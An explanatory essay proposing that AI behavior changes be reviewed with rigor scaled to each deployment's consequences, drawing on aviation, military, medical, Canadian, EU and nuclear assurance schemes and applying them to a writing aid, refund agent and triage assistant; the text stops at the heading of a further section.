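# Scaling the Review of AI Behavior Changes to the Consequences of Deployment

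## Background: how safety-critical software ties review to consequence

Safety-critical software is software whose failure can kill or injure people, destroy equipment or cause large financial losses. It helps fly aircraft, dose drugs and brake cars. Most published standards for this software require developers to produce more evidence before it goes into use if a failure could cause greater harm. For example, the software in a flight-control computer gets far more scrutiny than the software for the seat-back film menu.

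AI developers face a related problem, but their practices are much less settled. Companies keep changing their AI models after release, often many times a year. A behavior change is any change that alters what a deployed AI system says or does, and developers can make one in several layers of the system. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and further training on short answers makes its answers shorter. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. If a shop adds a line forbidding mention of competitors' products, its assistant's recommendations change the same day. Filters are separate programs that inspect the model's inputs or outputs, and an engineer can loosen one so that it stops blocking questions about drug doses. Tools are outside functions that the model can call, so an order-tracking assistant with a cancellation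 tool can cancel orders. Routing determines which of several models handles a request, so sending short questions to a cheaper model changes the answers even though the models themselves stay the same.

Only a change to the weights involves training. An engineer can make the others in minutes, and the user meets different behavior either way.

A hypothetical update makes a model more direct, with fewer caveats. Three products run on that model: a writing aid, a customer-service agent that can issue refunds, and a clinical triage assistant that suggests how urgently a patient needs care. If the writing aid leaves out a caveat, someone has to edit the text. The refund agent may become firmer in its decisions about who gets money as well as in its tone. The triage assistant might leave out the sentence telling a patient with jaw pain to rule out a heart attack.

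### The proposal and its rivals

The proposal is to review each behavior change with a rigor that depends on the harm a failure could do where the model is used. Rigor means the amount, kind and independence of the evidence a developer needs before releasing the change. A deployment is a model in use for a particular purpose, with particular users, tools and human checks. Its consequence class is a rating of the harm a failure there could credibly cause. Reach is how widely the change alters behavior, including on inputs that nobody meant to affect. Consequence class and reach together determine the change's review tier, which is a fixed level of rigor.

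A developer could instead apply one strict review to every change, which would remove the risk of putting a change in the wrong tier. But this would cause delays, because a wording fix for the writing aid and an urgent repair to a safety fault would wait in the same queue as a change to triage. Teams under that pressure tend to weaken the review until it suits the most common changes, which are usually low-stakes.

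The size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. Deleting the word "not" from a system prompt is a tiny edit, but it can reverse an instruction. Software teams are still more used to scaling review to size than to consequence. Lines of prompt, hours of training and number of files are easy to measure and hard to argue about.

A capability tier rates a model by what it could do or help someone do, whatever its intended use. The safety frameworks of the leading AI companies rely heavily on such ratings. This makes sense for misuse, since a person who wants help making a pathogen can ask for it through a writing aid. The ratings are less useful for ordinary error. The writing aid and the triage assistant get the same rating because they run on the same model, and a model too weak to help anyone build a weapon can still misjudge chest pain. A developer could reasonably review for both capability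 and consequence, since each catches different failures.

The last alternative is light review with fast rollback. Consumer web companies release a change to a small share of users, monitor metrics and revert within minutes if something looks wrong. When harm is visible and reversible, this may well work better than a long review before release, because real use reveals failures that no tester imagined. For example, a refund agent's mistakes show up in the accounts by evening. But a patient whom the triage assistant wrongly sends home may never appear in the developer's data, and restoring the old model does not help that patient.

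Much of the case for following consequence comes from precedent in other industries, so the details of how those industries do it matter.

### Levels and objectives in aviation

The clearest precedent is DO-178C, the standard for airborne software that the US standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed in 2011. Engineers first determine the most severe effect that a failure of the software could have on the aircraft. That effect determines the software's level, from A to E, and the level determines the objectives, or results, that the developer must demonstrate. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) identifies two measures of thoroughness in the scheme: how many objectives the software must meet, and how independent the people who check it must be from the people who develop it. Under *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE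 ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, guidance from the European regulator EASA, an applicant should satisfy every objective for the assigned level. Umer (2025), in *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*, stresses that the standard specifies what a team must achieve but lets the team choose its methods.

| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives | Of these, with independence |
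|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries, or a crew much less able to fly the aircraft | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: much smaller safety margin, possible minor injuries | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew, inconvenience for passengers | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

These counts match Ansys' *What is DO-178C?*, a guide from an engineering software company. Published sources agree on the total number of objectives but disagree on how many are independent. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, from a maker of testing tools, gives 33, 21, 8 and 5 for Levels A to D, which is three more at every level. The most likely explanation is that Rapita Systems included DO-178C's three objectives for liaison with the certification authority, which are the same at all four levels. LDRA's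 *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a technical paper from another tool maker, does not list the liaison table among those with independent objectives. If Rapita Systems did include those three, the lower figures are right.

The steps between levels are uneven. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, reconstructs the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit and tracks what each level contributes. Moving from D to C adds 36 objectives, because the developer must also verify the detailed requirements, the architecture and the source code, and must show that the tests execute every statement in the program. The steps to B and A add far fewer objectives and mainly change who does the checking. Moving from C to B adds seven objectives. Three concern compatibility with the target computer, three concern whether engineers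 can verify the requirements, architecture and code, and one is decision coverage, which means testing every outcome of every decision in the code. The same step requires independent checking for 13 more objectives, under either of the competing counts. Level A adds two objectives and 12 independence requirements, and Holloway and Graydon found that everything new at this level bears on confidence in the evidence.

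According to LDRA, independence here requires only that someone other than the author of an item verify it. That person can work for the same company and report to the same manager, and a suitably qualified tool can sometimes take their place. Independence matters because if one engineer writes both a piece of code and its tests, a single misreading of the requirement ends up in both, and the tests pass despite the error.

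Two features of the scheme limit what AI developers can borrow from it. First, DO-178C doesn't determine the software's level. A separate safety assessment of the whole aircraft system does, and Holloway and Graydon point out that software wrongly assigned Level D instead of Level A is more likely to retain undetected critical errors. (The flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX is the case people usually cite.) Second, meeting the objectives shows that software does what its requirements call for, but this ensures safety only if the requirements already cover every hazard. Holloway and Graydon doubt that DO-178C alone would serve communities in which software developers usually create their own requirements. AI developers mostly work that way, with no systems engineer to give them a complete list of what a "more direct" model must and must not do. The idea of grading review by consequence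 carries over to AI more easily than the 71 objectives do.

### The same idea in other industries

Three more standards grade rigor by consequence, each with its own scale.

| Standard and edition | Field | Levels, from lowest to highest | What sets the level | What rises with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, second edition, 2010 | Electronic safety systems in general | SIL 1 to SIL 4 | How much risk reduction the safety function must deliver | Strength of recommended techniques; independence of the assessors |
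| ISO 26262, second edition, 2018 | Road vehicles | QM (ordinary quality management), then ASIL A to D | Severity of injury, exposure to the situation, and whether the driver could avert harm | Recommended methods; independence of reviews |
| IEC 62304, 2006, amended 2015 | Medical device software | Class A to Class C | Injury the software could contribute to, after allowing for safeguards outside it | Documented design, verification and testing |

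Committees have been revising all three, so later editions may move the details. (The lettering is a trap for anyone reading across fields: A is the most demanding level in aircraft and the least demanding in cars and medical devices.)

ISO 26262 comes closest to what an AI deployment needs because its rating depends on more than severity. A fault that could kill someone gets a lower rating if the dangerous driving situation is rare or if most drivers could steer out of it. The rating deliberately excludes any estimate of how often the software will fail.

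### Why rigor stands in for a failure probability

To estimate the risk from a mechanical part, an engineer can combine its failure rate with the severity of a breakdown. The maker of a pump, for example, can estimate how often it wears out from the history of thousands of pumps of the same design.

The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), guidance from the US regulator for medical device makers, describes how software differs from hardware. Software does not wear out and is easy to copy perfectly, so almost all faults come from design and development. A fault on a rarely used branch of the program can stay hidden until long after release. Every copy has the same fault and fails on the same input, so a thousand installed copies running the same inputs are not a thousand independent trials.

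Testing cannot show that software meets the strictest failure limit. Rapita Systems gives the permitted rate for a catastrophic failure as one in a billion, which in aviation means per flight hour. If a program fails at a constant rate r per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−rT). To be 95 percent confident that r is no higher than one in a billion, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that a program failing at exactly that rate would have only a 5 percent chance of completing it. That takes about 3/r hours, or three billion, which is about 340,000 years on one machine. After any change to the program, the tester must start again because the earlier hours were run on different software.

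The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the US standard known as MIL-STD-882E, makes this argument for military systems. It describes the failure probability of a single software function as "difficult at best" to determine and rules out using historical data to estimate it. IEC 62304 avoids the estimate by having manufacturers assume, when they classify their software, that it will fail.

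So the standards use the care taken to find errors, which people can control and inspect, as a substitute for measurement. Holloway and Graydon repeatedly found that neither DO-178C nor its supporting document explains why a given set of objectives should be enough for a given level. Whether graded rigor reduces failures is a separate empirical question.

The argument applies only partly to AI models. A developer can sample thousands of a model's answers, and by the same arithmetic, 3,000 samples without a failure support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000, provided that the sampled prompts resemble what real users will send. That may be enough for a writing aid. A triage assistant that handles a million patients a year (an illustrative number) could pass the same test and still fail nearly a thousand of them. Supporting a lower failure rate requires more samples, including the rare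 cases that cause the harm, which a developer is least likely to have. Where those samples are missing, the developer has to rely on rigorous review, much as developers of aircraft software do.

### How MIL-STD-882E sets the level of rigor

MIL-STD-882E has the most explicit procedure for turning consequence into review tasks. Smith (2012) breaks this procedure into four steps in a conference briefing on the software part of the standard, also titled *MIL-STD-882E*.

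Analysts start by rating the severity of a hazard in the whole system. A Catastrophic hazard could cause death, permanent total disability, or a loss of at least $10 million. A Critical hazard could cause permanent partial disability, injuries that may put at least three people in hospital, or a loss of at least $1 million. A Marginal hazard could cause an injury that keeps someone off work for at least a day, or a loss of at least $100,000. Anything less severe is Negligible. Each category also has a criterion for environmental damage.

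Next they judge how much control the software has over that hazard, and use this in place of probability. Autonomous software acts when no one and nothing else could prevent the mishap. Semi-autonomous software either acts but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to intervene, or displays information that an operator must respond to at once. Redundant fault-tolerant software either issues commands that another party must complete or informs critical decisions, and in both cases independent safeguards cover each hazardous condition. Influential software supplies safety-related information for decisions, but no operator has to act on it to avoid a mishap. The last category is for software with no bearing on safety.

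The two ratings meet in a matrix that yields a software criticality index from 1, the most demanding, to 5.

| Software control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault-tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index then sets the minimum tasks, which the standard calls the level of rigor. It also sets the risk that the program must record if those tasks are unspecified or incomplete.

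| Index | Minimum tasks | Risk on record if the tasks are not done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing | High |
| 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design; in-depth safety testing | Serious |
| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing | Medium |
| 4 | Safety testing | Low |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers have confirmed the rating | Not a safety matter |

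In the fourth step, analysts check whether the team has done the work. If it has, they use the results to reassess the original hazard, so completing the tasks does not guarantee approval. If it has not, the program manager must either pay for the missing tasks or prepare a formal risk assessment for the proper authority to accept. For a High or Serious risk, a representative of the system's future users must also agree in writing.

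The invented update shows how the procedure divides review work among deployments. The definitions are meant for software that controls hardware, so applying them to a language model takes some interpretation, and the facts here are illustrative. Suppose the triage assistant proposes an urgency rating, a nurse examines every patient before setting the final one, and a separate alarm watches vital signs. A wrong rating could contribute to a death, so severity is Catastrophic. Control is redundant fault-tolerant, so the index is 2. If the hospital later lets the assistant order the night queue with nobody able to catch a mistake in time, control becomes autonomous and the index changes to the stricter 1, even though the model is the same. The refund agent pays up to $200 at a time and could make 1,000 wrong payments before staff reconcile the accounts. The potential loss of $200,000 is Marginal,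 and with autonomous control the index is 3. Requiring an employee to approve each payment, backed by independent checks, would change the index to the less strict 4. The writing aid has no bearing on safety, so its index is 5.

AI developers could most usefully copy the practice of treating missing evidence as a risk that someone must accept. In ordinary software practice, there is no record that a test was skipped. Under this approach, a developer who released the triage update without the index 2 tasks would have to record a Serious risk and find somebody willing to accept it.

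One weakness is that the index depends heavily on the control category. An analyst who decided that the triage assistant merely informs the nurse could call it influential and bring the index to 3. Another is that the tasks are broad, since "in-depth" testing can mean almost anything. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) also criticizes the standard's thin guidance on mitigation and borrows from the automotive standard to supplement it. The military services had already issued a companion guide to the tasks, the Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018).

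The standard may not last in this form. GlobalSpec's catalog entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists a version with one set of changes, dated September 2023, as the current edition. According to a 2024 briefing in the conference archive of NDIA, the US defense industry association, those changes dealt with harm to civilians, and a working group was to recommend whether to revise, cancel or partly replace the standard.

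### Why a change needs a review of its own

A recall analysis in the FDA's 2002 guidance is the best-known evidence that developers should repeat all of this for changes made after first release, rather than treat those changes as maintenance. The agency examined 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 (7.7 percent) to software. In 192 of those 242 (79 percent), the manufacturer introduced the defect in a change made after first production and distribution.

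The FDA analysis shows that most of the software defects behind those recalls entered after the original version had shipped, so a review that stopped at first release could not have caught them. It does not show that a change is riskier than a first release, because a device has one first release and may go through dozens of changes, and the FDA did not report how many changes caused no trouble or how large the harmful ones were. The devices are also around thirty years old.

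The FDA concluded from this experience that after any change, even a small one, the developer should analyze both the change itself and its effect on the entire system, then retest the unaltered parts that the change might have disturbed, because a small local change can have large effects elsewhere. It also warned that because software is so easy to change, managers come to believe it needs less control than hardware, when it needs more. The FDA said the amount of validation should depend on the software's complexity and safety risk, not the company's size or budget. It considered an evaluator who did not do the original work especially important for higher-risk uses. These principles remain in place because later FDA guidance on production and quality-system software replaced only one section of the 2002 document.

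All of this counts against using the size of a change as the only trigger for review. The argument is arguably stronger for AI models. In conventional code, an engineer can often trace which functions call the altered one. But when a developer retrains a model to be more direct, the same weights also produce its refund decisions and triage advice, and nobody can tell from the weights which answers will change.

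Changes around the software matter too. Under MIL-STD-882E, the program office must track new users, interfaces and missions after a system enters service, and analysts should reassess the control category when old software becomes part of a larger system. A hospital that starts using a general assistant for triage has made this kind of change without changing the model.

Umer offers some evidence that review at this depth can keep up with frequent releases, based on two comparable aerospace projects. One used a conventional sequential process. The other used an adapted form of Scrum, a method for building software incrementally in short cycles, with independent testers and certification staff included in the process. The short-cycle project met the objectives for Level A, the strictest level for aviation software, with 76 percent less effort per requirement than the sequential project and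 less than half its defect density. With only two projects, these differences could come from the teams or the products rather than the method. Umer also found that verification work grew because the team had to repeat it in every cycle.

### Graded rigor for machine learning

Standards bodies have begun to extend these schemes to machine learning, mostly by keeping the existing levels and changing the evidence required. In the car industry, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a publicly available specification, which is provisional and ranks below a full international standard. It builds on ISO 26262, so the vehicle's hazard analysis still determines how strict the safety requirements on an AI component are. The new material covers topics such as training data and the shortcomings of trained models. In aviation, EASA has published guidance that ties its machine-learning objectives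 to assurance levels and marks which objectives require independence. SAE and EUROCAE have worked on a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, and limited its first issue to models that finish learning before they enter service.

*Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) applies the older DO-178C objectives for Level C, one by one, to a neural network that recognizes runway signs. The trained network itself counts as the low-level requirements and the architecture, and peer review of the network meets the objective that low-level requirements conform to standards. For several objectives, the paper finds no counterpart in EASA's guidance. The exercise shows that a small network can pass through the existing process at a middle level. In ordinary software, however, a reviewer compares the code with a detailed written account of what it should do. Here the network takes the place of that account, so a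 reviewer has little to compare it with except the high-level requirements and the test results. Level C has only five independent objectives, so the result is weak evidence that the process would work at Levels A and B.

These efforts all concern a component with a defined function in a known vehicle or aircraft, where engineers can trace a failure to its worst effect and assign a level accordingly. The model behind the writing aid, the refund agent and the triage assistant has no single worst effect, so someone has to determine the worst effect separately for each deployment.

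## Assessing the consequences of a deployment

The assessor estimates how much harm the model could do in a deployment if it went wrong, then assigns the deployment a consequence class based on that estimate. The assessor can do this before anyone proposes a particular update. How likely a given update is to cause trouble depends mostly on its reach. It helps to assess that likelihood separately, because a team that feels sure of its update will be tempted to rate a dangerous deployment as safe.

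### From a list of failures to a rating

Assessing consequences starts with listing credible failures and tracing each one from the model's output to the harm. "The assistant suggests a routine appointment for a patient having a heart attack, and the nurse accepts it" is specific enough to rate, while "bad medical advice" is too vague. Writing out the path also keeps the list to a reasonable length. Almost any product could contribute to a death given enough coincidences, so a sensible rule is to count a failure as credible only when a model error and ordinary use are enough to cause the harm.

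Some consequences of a deployment occur far outside the product. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes an AI system that analyzes maintenance data from a power plant's turbines and finds jobs that staff could do less often. The system has no control over the reactor. But an assessor who looked only at the maintenance schedule would miss that less maintenance could cause more false turbine shutdowns, which can in turn shut down the reactor and put extra demand on its protection systems.

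For each failure on the list, the assessor then rates five factors.

Severity is the harm to each affected person if nothing stops the failure. MIL-STD-882E's thresholds cover injury, financial loss and environmental damage. An AI deployment can also wrongly deny someone a benefit or expose private information, so the scale needs to include those harms too.

The people exposed are those in a situation where the failure would hurt them, and there can be far fewer of them than there are users. Copies of a model share their faults, so the count should cover every site that uses the model. The nuclear regulators raise this concern about AI systems installed at several reactors, where one fault could appear at all of them at once.

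Authority is what the model can do before anyone approves it, which is roughly what MIL-STD-882E's control categories measure. Limits reduce authority, so an agent that can pay out up to $200 at a time has less of it than one with no payment limit.

The chance that a human catches the error needs its own rating, because a person with the power to overrule the model may have too little time to do so, or may see only what the model shows them. A clerk who reads only the assistant's summary lacks the independent evidence that a nurse gets by examining the patient. A hospital can measure the catch rate by putting known errors into a training exercise and counting how many the staff notice.

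Reversibility depends on whether anyone notices a failure and whether they can undo it. The refund agent's wrong payments show up in the accounts, but its wrong refusals may not, because some customers who are owed money will give up without complaining.

### Rating the three deployments

Three classes are enough for the running example. In the low class, the worst credible failure wastes someone's time or embarrasses them. In the medium class, it causes losses that the organization can mostly repair. In the high class, it could contribute to a death, a serious injury or another grave, irreversible loss. The facts and numbers in the table are illustrative.

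| Factor | Writing aid | Refund agent | Triage assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst credible failure | Drops a needed qualification from a letter | Pays or refuses refunds wrongly | Suggests that an urgent patient can wait |
| Severity | Embarrassment and rework | Up to $200 per customer, $200,000 before staff reconcile the accounts | Death |
| People exposed each week | 50,000 letter writers | 5,000 customers with disputed claims | 1,000 urgent patients |
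| Authority | Suggests text | Pays or refuses without approval | Proposes an urgency rating |
| Human check | The writer reads the draft | None before the decision | A nurse examines every patient |
| Reversibility | Easy until the letter goes out | Good for payments, poor for refusals | None after a death |
| Consequence class | Low | Medium | High |

The refund agent has the most authority of the three and the weakest human check, but it is in the medium class because the worst it can do is lose a limited amount of money. The triage assistant only makes suggestions, but it is in the high class because the nurse is the main safeguard against a wrong suggestion killing a patient, and an update could weaken that safeguard.

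### Worst credible harm and expected harm

The classes in the table come from the worst credible harm. An assessor could instead use expected harm, which is the average harm to expect once the likelihood of each failure and the number of people affected are taken into account. For an update that makes failures more common, the basic calculation is:

extra uncaught failures per week = N × r × d × (1 − c)

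Here N is the number of people who use the product each week, r is the share of them in a situation where a failure would cause harm, d is the rise in the failure rate, and c is the share of failures that someone catches in time. Multiplying the result by the average harm per failure gives the expected harm.

Suppose the triage assistant handles 20,000 patients a week and 5 percent of them, or 1,000, are urgent. If the more direct model misses urgent cases 2 percentage points more often, it gives the wrong advice to 20 more people a week. Two of these errors would get past nurses who catch 90 percent of them, and ten would get past nurses who catch half.

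The update can change how often nurses catch the model's mistakes as well as how often the model makes them. A caveat such as "rule out a heart attack" gives the nurse a reason to look again, and the new model writes fewer caveats. Suppose there are 1,000 urgent cases a week. If the old model missed 3 percent of them and nurses caught 90 percent of those misses, three patients a week were missed by both. If the new model misses 5 percent and nurses catch only 80 percent, both now miss ten patients a week, more than three times as many, although the model's own miss rate has less than doubled.

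An update to a mass-market assistant can harm many people, even though most use it for things like recipes and emails. Suppose the assistant has 500 million weekly users and 0.1 percent of them, or 500,000 people, are in a risky conversation, perhaps about suicide or stopping a medicine. If the update makes 1 percent of those conversations worse, it affects 5,000 people a week.

Most of those 5,000 people will be harmed less than a patient whose heart attack is missed. But if more than 20 of the worsened conversations (0.4 percent) end as badly as a missed urgent case, the update does more harm through the mass-market assistant than through the triage tool, even if nurses catch none of the tool's mistakes. An assessor who went by typical use would put the assistant in the low class, while one who went by the worst credible harm would put it in the high class. The second assessor would have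 to remember to include suicidal users, even though 99.9 percent of users are doing something else.

The worst-case method gives a higher rating than expected harm when severe failures are rare or reach few people. A small clinic that uses the same triage assistant for 50 patients a week sees two or three urgent ones, so the 2-point rise in the miss rate produces one extra miss about every 20 weeks. Expected harm would rate this clinic well below the large hospital. But each patient at the clinic faces the same risk as a patient at the hospital, and would have good reason to object to a lighter review.

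Minor failures can cause large expected harm when they are very common. If a giant retailer's refund agent wrongly refuses 100,000 customers a week, and each loses at most $200, together they could lose up to $20 million a week. Looking only at the worst outcome for one customer would miss most of the damage.

In *Risk Tiers*, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) argue for using expected harm, quantified wherever possible. Their memo came out of a meeting of experts that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative convened to work toward a standard for advanced AI. They would define each tier by a specific probability of a specific amount of harm, and set the safeguards it requires in advance. In one of their illustrations, an 85 percent chance of fairly insignificant harm and a 1 percent chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, but raising those chances to 95 percent and 5 percent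 might make both unacceptable.

The main argument for estimating harm is that capability tests show only what a model can do, not how that ability would affect people. Numerical estimates also let a developer see whether a safeguard makes harm less likely or less severe, and compare that benefit with the safeguard's cost. Shared measures would help governments judge the total risk from all companies, which is the risk society bears.

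Caputo and colleagues accept that this won't work everywhere. They consider cybersecurity a good candidate because the field has mature methods and existing systems for reporting attacks. They are much less hopeful about applying it to damage to fundamental rights or to AI systems that escape human control. Where risks can't be quantified well, they recommend basing tiers on a set of representative harmful scenarios, or on capability if scenarios don't work either.

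The nuclear regulators are more doubtful about putting numbers on AI failure. According to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, they found in their paper that there is not yet a way to calculate how likely an AI component is to fail. This is a serious problem for predicting expected harm, but it matters less for ranking deployments, because an assessor can assume a failure rate instead of predicting one, much as medical device makers do under IEC 62304. By applying the same 1-point rise in failures to every deployment, the assessor can use the formula to find which ones expose the most people with the weakest checks.

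Each method misses something that the other catches, so it is safer to rate every deployment both ways and keep the higher class. The small clinic then gets the same class as the hospital, and the giant retailer's agent moves above an ordinary refund agent. Deployments will sometimes get more review than they need. For borderline cases, Caputo and colleagues recommend a safety buffer that puts a system just under a threshold into the higher tier. They would make the buffer wider where measurement is poor and where the possible harm is greater.

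### Canada's points system

Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire before they use an automated system to make or support administrative decisions about people. The questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The percentage of the 169 risk points that a system receives determines its impact level, which determines many of the department's duties. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains the duties for outside review.

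| Impact level | Share of maximum score | Typical effects of a decision | Peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | None |
| 2 | 26–50% | Likely reversible and short-term | At least one expert |
| 3 | 51–75% | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | At least one expert |
| 4 | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | At least two experts, who write at least two independent reports |

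The descriptions of typical effects come from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Under that text, a human must make the final decision at levels 3 and 4. A level 3 system also needs approval from the department's deputy head, and a level 4 system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

The questionnaire covers nearly all the factors above, including health, rights, economic interests, reversibility and the role of human judgment, but its scoring averages the answers, which can hide a severe harm that a worst-case rating would catch. Questions about impact are worth at most 52 points, fewer than the 55 for questions about data. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and no points elsewhere would score 31 percent, which is level 2, though no real project would score zero on everything else.

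Two other scoring rules can also lower a system's score. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so ignorance makes a system look safer. Under MIL-STD-882E, by contrast, missing safety work is recorded as a risk. A department that earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points can take 15 percent off its risk score. A system with 90 risk points would then drop from 53 percent to 45 percent, and from level 3 to level 2.

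Peer reviewers provide some protection against a wrong impact level, because their first task is to check it. If they find errors that call for a new assessment, they should stop until the department has dealt with them. But level 1 systems have no peer reviewer to notice if one belongs at a higher level. The Government of Canada's published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one system that sorts and triages content show a score of 30 and an impact level of 1. The department therefore needed no peer review and could let the system make decisions without direct human involvement.

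Departments must update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. An update that makes a model more direct might not count as such a change, since the system would still perform the same function for the same people.

### The EU's high-risk class

The EU AI Act has a much coarser scale. It bans a few practices and requires openness about some others, but most review duties depend on whether a system is high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can be high-risk. The first covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside conformity assessment. The second covers uses listed in the act's Annex III.

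Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. The provider classifies its own system under the supervision of national authorities. The provider does not have to estimate severity or count the people exposed, because legislators made those judgments when they wrote the list. The list makes classification quicker, but it can leave out a dangerous use that nobody thought to include.

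The triage assistant fairly clearly counts as high-risk. According to Osborne Clarke, a law firm, the draft guidelines classify systems that prioritize emergency-department patients as high-risk, even if they make no formal clinical assessment. A chatbot that judges the urgency of a mental health crisis could also qualify, but tools for managing appointments do not. The refund agent and the writing aid are probably not high-risk.

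The writing aid's position depends on how its provider sells it. Under the draft guidelines, a system that its provider presents as suitable for almost anything counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. A line in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing promotes those uses. A hospital that turns a general assistant into a triage tool can itself take on the provider's legal duties, because it has changed the intended purpose. (The act also has separate duties for the developers of general-purpose models.)

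A system on the Annex III list is not classed as high-risk if it qualifies for an exemption under Article 6(3). According to a Burns Media compliance guide, the exemption covers systems that perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a human has already finished, detect patterns with proper human review, or do preparatory work. Systems that profile people cannot use the exemption, and a provider that relies on it must document its reasoning and register the system. A system that materially affects the outcome does not qualify, so a triage provider would struggle to argue that its tool only prepares the nurse's decision if the suggested rating influences how long patients wait.

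None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were originally due to apply in August 2026 to Annex III systems and in August 2027 to systems in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance harder than expected. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By that month, only one of the supporting standards, on quality management, had been published.

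The same regulation narrows the first route by tightening the definition of a safety component. A system now counts only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems meant only for convenience, efficiency or user assistance do not count. The nuclear example shows the weakness of relying on purpose. The maintenance tool's makers intended it to save work, but its failure could still put stress on a reactor's safety systems.

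The Commission published the draft guidelines in May 2026 and, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. They will not be binding.

### Consequence and autonomy in nuclear plants

The nuclear regulators use two axes, without a score, to sort AI systems into four regions. The axes are the significance of an AI failure for safety or security and the AI's autonomy. In region 1, both are low, and developers may have more freedom in how they use the system. Region 2 combines low significance with high autonomy. In region 3, a failure could seriously affect safety, but people can verify the output before acting on it, as with a tool that helps engineers design a safety system. In region 4, a failure matters just as much, but people cannot check the output in time. The regulators' example is an algorithm that controls or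 protects the plant.

The regulators' treatment of time is the most useful part of their approach for AI developers. Under this approach, an employee's ability to check each output counts for little as human supervision if the check takes an hour and the system acts within a second. A region 4 system must either work correctly or have sturdier equipment around it to limit the damage. The regulators add that simpler technology may be the better choice, and that some uses may be impossible to justify if failure would be bad enough.

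The paper is nonbinding advice, and the regulators do not claim that their chart measures risk. The chart also has no axis for the number of people exposed, so it would help little in assessing the mass-market assistant.

The next table applies each scheme to the running example. The ratings are illustrative, and most of the schemes would not apply to these companies. The Canadian row uses the scheme's descriptions of typical effects because calculating a score would require answers to all the questions.

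| Scheme | Writing aid | Refund agent | Triage assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three consequence classes | Low | Medium | High |
| MIL-STD-882E index (1 is strictest) | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Canadian impact level (4 is strictest) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | Probably not high-risk | Probably not high-risk | High-risk |
| Nuclear regions | 1 | 2 | 3, or 4 if it orders the night queue alone |

All five schemes treat the triage assistant most strictly. Four also call for some extra attention to the refund agent, but the EU's high-risk rules probably don't. A company guided only by the EU class would review a change to the refund agent no more carefully than a change to the writing aid.

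### How consistently people classify

Any of these schemes works only if different assessors give the same deployment roughly the same rating, and there is little evidence on whether they do so for AI. In 2023 the German initiative appliedAI tried to sort 106 AI systems into the EU's proposed classes and found that the class of many was unclear. The act's text was not yet final, and the Commission has since drafted many worked examples, so more of these cases may be clear today. Counting unclear cases also doesn't measure disagreement, because two assessors can each feel certain and still choose different classes. Measuring how often that happens would require a study in which several people rate the same systems independently.

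Car makers have more experience with this problem, because all three of the ratings behind an ISO 26262 level (severity, exposure and the driver's ability to avert harm) leave room for judgment. To address this, Siddartha Khastgir and colleagues wrote explicit rules for the ratings in 2017, tried them in a workshop with functional-safety experts, and then adjusted them. Explicit rules would also work well for AI deployments. An instruction such as "count a human check only if the person sees evidence that did not come from the model" leaves less room for disagreement than asking reviewers to rate oversight from 1 to 5.

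AI assessors will probably disagree most about how many errors the human check catches, and this estimate has a large effect on the result. In the triage example, an assessor who believes that nurses catch 90 percent of errors expects two extra uncaught errors a week, while one who believes they catch 50 percent expects ten.

Numerical scoring still requires this kind of judgment. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* warns that scores from tools like Canada's can create risks when they are wrong or misread, especially where users have little guidance. Near the boundary between levels 1 and 2, at about 43 points, a single answer can determine whether an outside expert reviews the system. If two assessors rate each factor independently before comparing answers, they can at least see where they disagree and look for evidence to settle it.

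## Judging how far a behavior change reaches

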